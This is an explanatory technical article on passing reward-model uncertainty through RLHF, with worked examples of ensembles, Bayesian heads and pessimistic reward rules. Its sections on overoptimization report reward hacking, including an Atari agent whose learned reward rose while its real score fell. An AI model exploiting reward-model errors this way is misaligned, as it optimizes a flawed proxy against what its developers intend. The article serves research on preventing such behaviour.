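# Carrying reward-model uncertainty into policy training and action choice

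## How reward uncertainty is lost between the reward model and the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a helpful answer or a well-written summary. People compare outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, a general term for anything that chooses actions or writes answers.

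A reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, so the true reward for many answers remains uncertain. More judgements would reduce this reward uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. They would not eliminate rater disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty), which arises because people want different things and sometimes make mistakes. In the usual pipeline, the policy receives one number for each answer, with no indication of how strongly the judgements support it.

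### From pairwise judgements to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score each with the reward model and make the high-scoring ones more probable. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer directly, but learned rewards are still used for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone.

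A judgement is usually a choice between two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Nobody scored either answer, so the reward model has to infer scores from many such choices.

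The standard bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that either answer is preferred is 50%. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the recorded comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the loss, so the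 data determine only the differences between rewards and leave the zero point arbitrary.

Lambert describes the most common implementation of a reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer converts the network's internal representation at the last token (word fragment) of the answer into a single score, which is the same each time the network scores the same answer. For LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, Liu and colleagues give the length of the representation as 4,096 numbers.

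The Bradley-Terry probability describes how a rater is expected to choose, but not how much evidence supports that prediction. A prediction of 50% may rest on a thousand comparisons that split evenly, or it may come from a network extrapolating to a kind of answer that no rater ever saw. Annotators often disagree in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula provide no measure of uncertainty.

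### From a score to a policy

Maximizing the score alone would ruin a language model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward model is perfect. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, typically the instruction-following model from the first step. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include this cost, according to Lambert. The objective is:

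maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The larger the coefficient β, the more reward the policy must gain to offset the penalty for a given divergence.

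This objective has an exact ideal solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. π_opt is the optimum because, for each prompt, its formula lets us rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt. Training starts from the reference model and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the better-scoring answer ends up with 73% of their joint probability when β = 1 and 88% when β = 0.5.

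Real training only approximates this solution through many small steps on sampled answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score usually comes once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. An answer of several hundred words may contain one claim that raters have judged many times and another unlike anything in their data, but the policy gets a single score covering both.

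The KL penalty restrains a policy that would otherwise exploit a faulty score, and Liu and colleagues credit it with stabilizing training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. But it is a poor substitute for reward uncertainty because its size depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an answer. A rare kind of answer receives the same penalty whether raters have compared thousands like it or none.

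### Where the doubt disappears

Suppose a developer trains an ensemble of five reward models on the same task and uses their disagreement to estimate reward uncertainty. Each model scores two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Assume that the scores share a common scale and that each model is equally likely to be right.

| Answer | Scores from the five reward models | Mean | Variance (dividing by five) |
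|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, −1 | 7 | 16 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |

The mean here is the posterior mean reward, the average of the plausible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A's mean is one point higher than B's. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β = 1, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time. Five scores of 7 for A would have given the same mean and therefore the same policy.

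Reward uncertainty is lost because expected reward is linear in the reward function. For any fixed policy, averaging its expected reward over the plausible reward functions gives the same value as its expected reward under their average. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so the spread of plausible rewards has no effect on the training objective. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove the general result for expected return, adapting an argument from 2007. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the policy optimal for the posterior mean also minimizes Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall against a policy designed with knowledge of the true reward.

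The spread still matters after training. If one of the four agreeing models is right, the trained policy earns about 8.2 on average over the two answers, compared with 7.5 for the reference model. If the fifth model is right, the trained policy earns about 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the reference model. The probability-weighted average gain is about 0.23, so the training run scores as an improvement under the objective, equal to a risk-free gain of the same size.

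An early and influential RLHF system lost reward uncertainty in the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They fitted an ensemble of reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and trained the policy on the average of the normalized outputs. They used the variance across the ensemble, an estimate of reward uncertainty, to choose which pairs of clips people would see next, but not to train the policy. The estimate was crude even for choosing clips, and in some tasks using it this way made performance worse.

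Removing the separate reward model does not restore the uncertainty. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, skips that model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues derive it by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities. The reward is still one number per answer, but it is now implicit in the policy, so a developer has no separate score to adjust.

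### Why carry the doubt further

A developer doesn't need to consider the spread of reward estimates if the goal is the highest average reward and the estimate of that average is sound. Hahami and colleagues therefore treat averaging an ensemble as the risk-neutral rule. The argument for using the spread applies when the estimate is unsound, the average is the wrong goal, or the system could do something other than answer.

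Optimizing a policy against a reward model makes the model's scores less reliable. A learned score is the true value of an answer plus an error, so a policy that raises the score will move towards answers with large positive errors as well as those with large true value. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it was fitted to and still give inaccurate scores to the trained policy's answers, because these were rare or absent in those comparisons. The result is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In language models, this often produces repetitive or overlong answers that score well but that people dislike.

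*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Atari experiments published the same year. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score under the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Further human feedback during training can correct such errors as the agent finds them, but feedback is expensive and comes after the behaviour it corrects. Lowering the reward wherever the reward model is unsure would discourage the policy from moving there at all. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper, attributes overoptimization partly to the reward model's single deterministic score. That explains only some of the errors. In the example, the low fifth score reveals the problem,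 but if all five models had made the same mistake about A, their spread would have been zero.

The other hope concerns how a system behaves when it is unsure what people want. In an early statement of it, Leike and colleagues proposed that an agent with good uncertainty estimates could defer to a human or make risk-averse decisions when its uncertainty about the reward was large, for instance on inputs unlike its training data. Some of the outcomes they wanted to avoid would be unacceptable even if the agent performed well on average, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients or a personal assistant sending an email it should never have written. They also judged that the deep learning methods of 2018 could not estimate uncertainty well enough to handle unfamiliar situations reliably.

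Their overview of problems and remedies connects uncertainty estimates with the cost of feedback, unfamiliar inputs, and the gap between the reward model and what the trained agent actually pursues, but does not list them as a remedy for reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in the reward. To reduce overoptimization, training only needs to steer the policy away from doubtful answers, and the finished policy need not recognize doubt. A system that defers, however, must react to doubt while in use, and this ability has to be tested separately.

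### Where uncertainty can re-enter

A developer can reintroduce reward uncertainty at five places. The most direct is the reward, which the developer can lower before the policy receives it, by an amount that depends on the disagreement. Answer A leads answer B by only one point, so any deduction of more than one point puts B ahead. Alternatively, the developer can leave A's score of 7 alone and change the size of the update, so that doubtful answers such as A change the policy's weights less than well-supported ones do.

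The objective for the whole policy can preserve more of the uncertainty. A developer can evaluate a complete policy under each of the five reward models, rather than averaging them first, and require acceptable results under all five or under the worst few. The objective is then no longer linear, because a policy's worst result depends on how the reward models disagree across all its answers together.

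In best-of-N sampling, a trained policy generates N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors. The selection rule can account for uncertainty in the scores and return a different answer, without changing the policy's weights.

The last point where uncertainty can be lost is the set of available actions. A policy that can only write A or B can act on its doubt only by choosing between them. A developer can add an abstain action, which ends the task or hands it to a person for a reward fixed in advance, or an ask action, which carries a penalty and returns information about the reward. Asking changes the problem more than abstaining does, because the policy can then choose A after one reply and B after another. Its expected reward then depends on more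 than the two means, and asking is valuable because the five reward models disagree.

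## Obtaining an uncertainty estimate that can be passed on

All of these interventions need an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about an answer. The estimate should measure uncertainty about the reward rather than disagreement among raters, and it must require little enough compute to run on every answer the policy samples in training.

### Reward uncertainty and rater disagreement

Rater disagreement and reward uncertainty can each lead a reward model to predict an even split. If a thousand raters compare a two-sentence summary of a news article with a full-page one and half of them choose each, the cause is rater disagreement. If a reward model trained on English conversations predicts an even split between two answers about Japanese contract law, the cause is reward uncertainty, and a few hundred comparisons might change the prediction substantially.

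An ensemble can separate the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, sets out the standard decomposition. If each reward model predicts a probability p that a rater will prefer one answer to another, then:

variance of the rater's choice = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of the predicted probability p across models measures reward uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures rater disagreement. If five models all predict 0.5, the variance is 0 and the average is 0.25. If they predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the two still add up to 0.25, but about half of that (0.128) is now reward uncertainty.

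Some reward models predict a variance directly. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) added an output layer that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. In one version, training minimizes, up to a constant, log σ + (R − μ)²/(2σ²) for each rating R. This loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared distance of the ratings from μ. If half the ratings for some kind of answer are 0 and half are 4, the best fit is μ = 2 and σ = 2, whether there are ten ratings or ten thousand. So σ measures rater disagreement. On an unfamiliar answer, σ is extrapolated, as μ is, and the loss does nothing to make it large. To estimate reward uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three such models and measured the largest gap between their scores.

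Penalizing σ would therefore push the policy away from subjects people disagree about, even where the average reward is well established. It would do little to discourage unfamiliar answers, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. More data would not remove the penalty. A developer may have good reasons to avoid divisive answers, but that is a decision about whose preferences count and does not protect against reward-model errors. Variance is a coarse summary even for that purpose, because *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings often form opposed clusters instead of scattering around a mean.

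An estimate meant to measure a reward model's uncertainty can easily measure disagreement between raters instead. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model for the range of judgements a diverse population would make of a text, with a wider range where people would disagree strongly. That range estimates rater disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, using the spread across an ensemble for reward uncertainty and the spread across several people's ratings of the same action for rater disagreement. A single measure of total uncertainty is a poor substitute for either. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that rater disagreement in data on summaries varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to mask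 reward uncertainty.

### Estimation methods and their costs

The most direct method is to train a full ensemble of k reward models with different random seeds and use the standard deviation of their scores as the estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run even three separate reward models during reinforcement learning, because all of them had to be in memory at once. Small ensembles also give rough estimates. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated variance at √(2/(k − 1)) for bell-shaped uncertainty, which is about 71% for five models and 32% for twenty.

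An ensemble needs less compute and storage if its members share one network and each has its own small output layer, or head. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports the training time and disk space for Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. Training one complete reward model took 51 hours on four A40 graphics processors. Training ten heads on the frozen network took another seven hours. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the whole ensemble took up 9.34 GB of disk space, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate models.

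The saving reduces diversity because every head uses the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents an answer in the network. If the embedding leaves out a flaw, no head can detect it. Linear heads on a frozen network also have a convex loss, so heads trained to convergence on the same plentiful data end up almost identical, and their spread depends largely on when training stopped. *RewardUQ* uses heads with hidden layers and adds a term to the loss that pulls each head towards its own random starting point.

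Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network as well. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two narrow trainable ones. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone worked poorly on a network that had never predicted rewards, so they first trained the shared network on part of the data.

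Dropout needs only one trained model to estimate uncertainty. It switches off some of the network's internal units at random, so leaving it on during scoring gives a slightly different score each time. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the last layer of a model trained with direct preference optimization, and uses the spread of the implicit reward over 20 random selections of units as the uncertainty estimate.

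The Bayesian linear head replaces the ensemble with a formula. It treats the weights of a single linear head as uncertain and approximates their distribution with a Gaussian centred on the fitted values, a step called the Laplace approximation. For an answer with embedding z, the standard deviation of the score is:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

H is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. The sum runs over the training comparisons, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers. Each comparison is weighted by w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the head's weights toward zero.

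Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and λ = 1. The data contain 400 nearly even comparisons (w = 0.25), and in each one the answers differ by 1 in the first number and by 0 in the second. H is then diagonal, with entries 101 and 1. An answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of about 0.10, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, the same as before any data arrived.

*RewardUQ* leaves out w to avoid recomputing the sum whenever the head changes. Since w is never above 0.25, this gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight, which would halve the 0.10 in the example. The results need rescaling before they can be read as standard deviations.

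The table compares resource requirements for a network with M parameters, a linear head with L, an adapter with A and an embedding of d numbers. The parameter counts for the three ensembles come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Parameters to store | Work to score one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k(M + L) | k passes through the network |
| Linear heads | M + kL | One pass |
| LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | k passes |
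| Dropout before the last layer | M + L (plus a reference model if the reward is implicit) | One pass per stored network, with the last layer repeated k times |
| Bayesian linear head | M + L, plus d² numbers for H⁻¹ | One pass and about d² multiplications |

Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 70B's embedding has 8,192 numbers, so d² is about 67 million, which is small compared with the network's 70 billion parameters. However, the formula covers only uncertainty about the last layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) extended the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights inside the network.

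### The additive-constant trap

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant that varies from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes a minimum or median across reward models meaningless, because each model may have a different constant. Differing constants also distort the standard deviation across models.

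Suppose two reward models score answers A and B to the same prompt. One gives them 1 and 0, while the other gives them 9 and 10. Each model scores a different answer one point higher, so the evidence is symmetric and both means are 5. The standard deviation (dividing by two) is 4 for A and 5 for B, so subtracting one standard deviation from each mean would put A one point ahead. If we first subtract each model's own average for the prompt, both standard deviations fall to 0.5 and the false preference for A disappears.

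Eisenstein and colleagues build the correction into training. In the form that *RewardUQ* uses, each member's loss gains a centring term:

γ · average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The coefficient γ is small, such as 0.01. For any given difference between the two rewards, the term is smallest when they add up to zero, so it pulls every member toward the same zero point. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although its parameter search set γ to zero for some base models. Reward models trained on absolute ratings don't need this term, because the ratings fix the zero point.

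Constants added to each head's scores cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so a developer can check whether they explain the heads' disagreement by computing the variance of that difference. In the ten-head Gemma ensemble, the variance of single scores averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The variance of the differences was also substantial, so constants could not explain all of the disagreement.

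The Bayesian linear head has a related problem, because comparisons reduce its uncertainty only in directions where the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt differ. If part of the embedding encodes the prompt alone, comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about its weight, and this uncertainty inflates u for every answer without affecting which is better. Replacing z with the difference between two answers' embeddings removes this excess uncertainty.

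### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares methods by evaluating the uncertainty estimates themselves, whereas most earlier work adopted one method and judged it by the policy it produced. It covers 20 small heads with hidden layers, eight LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The starting networks were Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained to predict rewards from about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout runs stopped at 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. Training used three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and testing used RewardBench, a standard set of prompts with a better and a worse answer.

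Each method produces an interval around each score, a multiple of u wide on either side. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. For example, a model with 80 correct predictions (60 confident) and 20 incorrect ones (5 confident) scores about 0.58.

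To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions by stated probability and averaged the gap between that probability and how often the favoured answer was actually better. A second measure counts only violations of the bounds, such as a lower bound of 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.6. Very wide intervals would pass this second test without being informative, so the ranking score is also needed.

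No method was best in every setting, and the network's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback. Both methods rely on a frozen embedding, and both did much better when built on Skywork models. When built on general Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the network itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration differed less, with average gaps mostly below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds.

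The case for starting from a trained reward model is strong, but part of the gain comes from better accuracy, which also raises the ranking score. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its results apply only to existing answers.

### Checks before using an estimate

An uncertainty estimate must at least be calibrated on held-out pairs. The usual training data make this harder because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label, as Hahami and colleagues note. They suggest keeping the raters' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

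Well-calibrated predictions do not guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate. In Gleave and Irving's main experiments, which used human comparisons of summaries, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated. To test whether ensemble disagreement tracked error, they trained one model on the full dataset and used it as an artificial rater whose choice probabilities they knew exactly. When they trained ensembles on part of the data with this rater's labels, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. The largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, but most ensembles still share a starting network.

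*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a simpler test that needs no artificial rater. It ranks test items by estimated uncertainty and measures the prediction error on the least uncertain half. If the estimate is useful, predictions should be clearly more accurate on that half than on the rest. But with real ratings, an estimate of rater disagreement can also pass this test, because noisy ratings are harder to predict.

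A developer can distinguish rater disagreement from reward uncertainty by changing the data. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed a growing share of training labels to simulate rater disagreement, then tested the models on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese to probe reward uncertainty. The uncertainty of their own model, which predicts a mean and a variance, rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell. It was also higher on the unfamiliar material than on ordinary chat, whereas a five-member ensemble gave similar uncertainty in every domain.

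Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty by the average overlap between the reward distributions of different answers, not by the predicted variance. This overlap also rises when the means lie close together, so a dataset whose answers all receive similar scores would look uncertain even if every score were well founded. Their result therefore need not contradict the argument that a mean-and-variance model captures only rater disagreement. The flat result for the ensemble is still a reason for caution, though different constant offsets among its members could also hide a real change.

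The unfamiliar outputs that matter most are those that optimization produces. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of 770 million parameters on summary comparisons. The models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, at 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two models that differed in their pretraining seed chose different winners from 16 sampled answers more than half the time. Their agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially under a weak KL penalty. Similarly, the penalty from Yang and colleagues' Laplace estimate grew as best-of-N sampling selected from more answers.

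A developer can repeat this check by scoring answers from successive policy checkpoints, or from best-of-N with increasing N, and plotting the uncertainty of score differences against the reward. If the reward rises while the uncertainty stays flat, a penalty based on that estimate will not restrain the policy, and the ensemble members may share the same error.

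## Choosing a formula that lowers uncertain rewards

To lower uncertain rewards, a developer needs a formula that turns the plausible rewards for each answer into a single number, the effective reward. The developer then trains the policy on that number instead of the average, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The formulas differ mainly in how much weight they give to a reward model whose score differs from the others. For answer A in the earlier example, which four reward models score at 9 and a fifth at −1, published formulas can give effective rewards from 7 down to −9.

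### Five rules

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. A lower confidence bound subtracts k standard deviations from the mean instead of a multiple of the variance. A lower quantile is the value that a given fraction of the plausible rewards fall below.

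| Rule | Effective reward of A | B overtakes A when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | Never |
| Minimum | −1 | Always |
| Mean − λ · variance | 7 − 16λ | λ is above 1/16 |
| Mean − k · standard deviation | 7 − 4k | k is above 1/4 |
| Lower quantile | −1 below the 20% level, 9 above it | The level is below 20% |

All five reward models score B at 6, so every rule leaves it there.

The mean offers little protection because a single reward model that badly overestimates an answer pulls up the average. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the answer. Adding reward models makes this rule more pessimistic even if the true uncertainty is the same, so the size of the ensemble acts as a hidden setting, although Coste and colleagues count having nothing to tune as an advantage of the rule. If the plausible rewards follow a bell curve, the lowest of five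 scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

The variance rule deducts less than the standard-deviation rule when disagreement is small and more when it is large. With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, both deduct 8 points from A and leave it at −1. If an answer's standard deviation is 0.5, the variance rule deducts about 0.1 and the standard-deviation rule deducts 1. If the standard deviation is 8, the deductions are 32 and 16. Yang and colleagues tried both rules on the same Bayesian reward model in best-of-N sampling and found similar performance, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance rule.

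They also extended the penalty to an ensemble of n Bayesian reward models, each with its own variance. Their formula treats the models' errors as independent, so the variance of the average score is the sum of the variances divided by n². Five models with a variance of 4 each would give 0.8. This understates the uncertainty if the models share an error. The formula also leaves out the spread between the models' scores, so five confident models that disagreed sharply about an answer would produce almost no deduction.

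These rules only move a policy away from answers whose rewards are more uncertain than those of other answers to the same prompt. They don't make it cautious about the prompt as a whole, because the ideal policy depends only on the reward differences between answers to that prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt makes every possible answer equally uncertain, they all get the same deduction, which cancels out.

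### One formula behind three of the rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance rule are all versions of one formula. They start from p(r), the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer, and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost for moving away from p, and the effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

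r_eff = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

A large β makes it expensive to depart from p. To find the minimum, let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and define the tilted distribution Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence shows that every Q satisfies:

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

The last term does not depend on Q, and the divergence from Q* is smallest, at zero, when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore:

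r_eff = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

In finance, the same expression is called the entropic risk measure. The algebra is like that in the derivation of the ideal policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed.

For answer A, p gives each of the five scores a probability of 20%. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of −1 to about 40%. The expected reward falls to 4.95 and the penalty adds 1.09, so A's effective reward is about 6.05, barely ahead of B. At β = 0.5, the adversary moves almost all the probability to −1. The penalty adds 0.5 · log 5, or about 0.8, so A's effective reward is about −0.2.

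As β grows without limit, the adversary has to stay at p and the formula returns the mean. As β approaches zero, moving becomes free and the formula returns the minimum. If p is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other shapes, that expression is the start of a series:

r_eff = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

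The variance rule leaves out κ₃ and κ₄. Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low rewards. The other term, κ₄, measures how much heavier the tails are than a bell curve's.

The standard-deviation rule comes from a slightly different adversary, one that faces no penalty for divergence but may not exceed a fixed limit ε. Shifting a bell curve down by d points produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so the largest permitted shift is σ√(2ε). The effective reward is then μ − kσ with k = √(2ε), so k = 2 corresponds to ε = 2. Choosing between variance and standard deviation therefore means choosing whether to penalize the adversary's divergence or cap it.

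### Where the Gaussian version fails

The variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) is easy to compute, but five scores like A's do not follow a bell curve. The table compares the rule with the exact formula for A.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.05 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −793 |

For β above about 1.4, the Gaussian version lowers A's reward too little, because it leaves out A's long tail of low rewards. For β below about 1.4, it lowers the reward too much, and for β below 1, the result is lower than every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores can justify a result that low.

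Five reward models are only a sample, and a sixth might score A lower than −1, which justifies going somewhat below the lowest score but not as far as −9. At β = 0.5, the adversary in the Gaussian version shifts the whole bell curve down by σ²/β, which is 32 points or eight standard deviations. Five scores contain no information about that part of the distribution, so the result depends entirely on the assumed shape.

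Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, where the exact formula has its own problems. Because the logarithm is concave, the exact formula's estimate from a finite sample is too high on average, and this bias grows as σ/β increases. At small β, a single low score also determines nearly the whole result. Their advice is reasonable when σ²/(2β) is small compared with the range of the scores. A developer who needs a smaller β could use the exact formula, or keep the Gaussian version from falling far below the lowest score. A Bayesian linear head formally avoids the mismatch because its distribution is Gaussian by construction, but its far tail is still an assumption.

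### Choosing λ

Hahami and colleagues propose setting the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so that the developer doesn't have to tune λ. They note that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal, and published settings suggest that they usually should not be. In one experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The proposed rule would have set λ to 50, 500 times as large. The bottom row of the table shows that, at that coefficient, the exact formula is almost identical to the minimum, while the Gaussian version gives a value that bears no relation to the scores.

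Most developers therefore choose λ by experiment. For best-of-N sampling, Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best but that most reasonable values did well, and they suggested that tuning might be unnecessary. Sun and colleagues later reused 0.5 for an ensemble of five reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, although the value came from much smaller models. Coste and colleagues found that the choice of λ mattered little for their own reward models, but because of λ's units, this may not be true for others.

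If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, A's mean becomes 70 and B's becomes 60, but A's variance rises from 16 to 1,600. B now overtakes A when λ exceeds 1/160 instead of 1/16, so an unchanged λ would penalize uncertainty ten times as heavily relative to the rewards. The standard deviation only rises from 4 to 40, so the threshold for k stays at 1/4. The minimum and the quantile level also need no adjustment. In the entropic formula, β has the same units as the reward, so multiplying both by 10 gives the same ranking. It also gives the same ideal policy if the KL coefficient is multiplied by 10 too. This is the best argument for writing λ as 1/(2β), even if the adversary's β differs from the policy's.

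The reward scale varies with the quality of the labels, even though a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, an answer that raters truly prefer 95% of the time wins only about 73% of the recorded comparisons, so an ideal fit shrinks its lead from 3 points to about 1. The disagreement in the ensemble need not shrink with it. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels, the variance across the ensemble started out much higher than with clean labels. With the same λ, the penalty would count for far more relative to differences in quality.

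Reward models can also disagree enough for a moderate λ to determine which response scores higher. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the variance across ten heads trained on the same data ranged from 3 to 14. At λ = 0.5, the deductions would range from 1.5 to 7 points. That 5.5-point difference exceeds a 3-point lead, which already corresponds to a 95% preference. Arbitrary constants in the scores probably account for part of this variance, so a developer should centre each model's scores before choosing λ.

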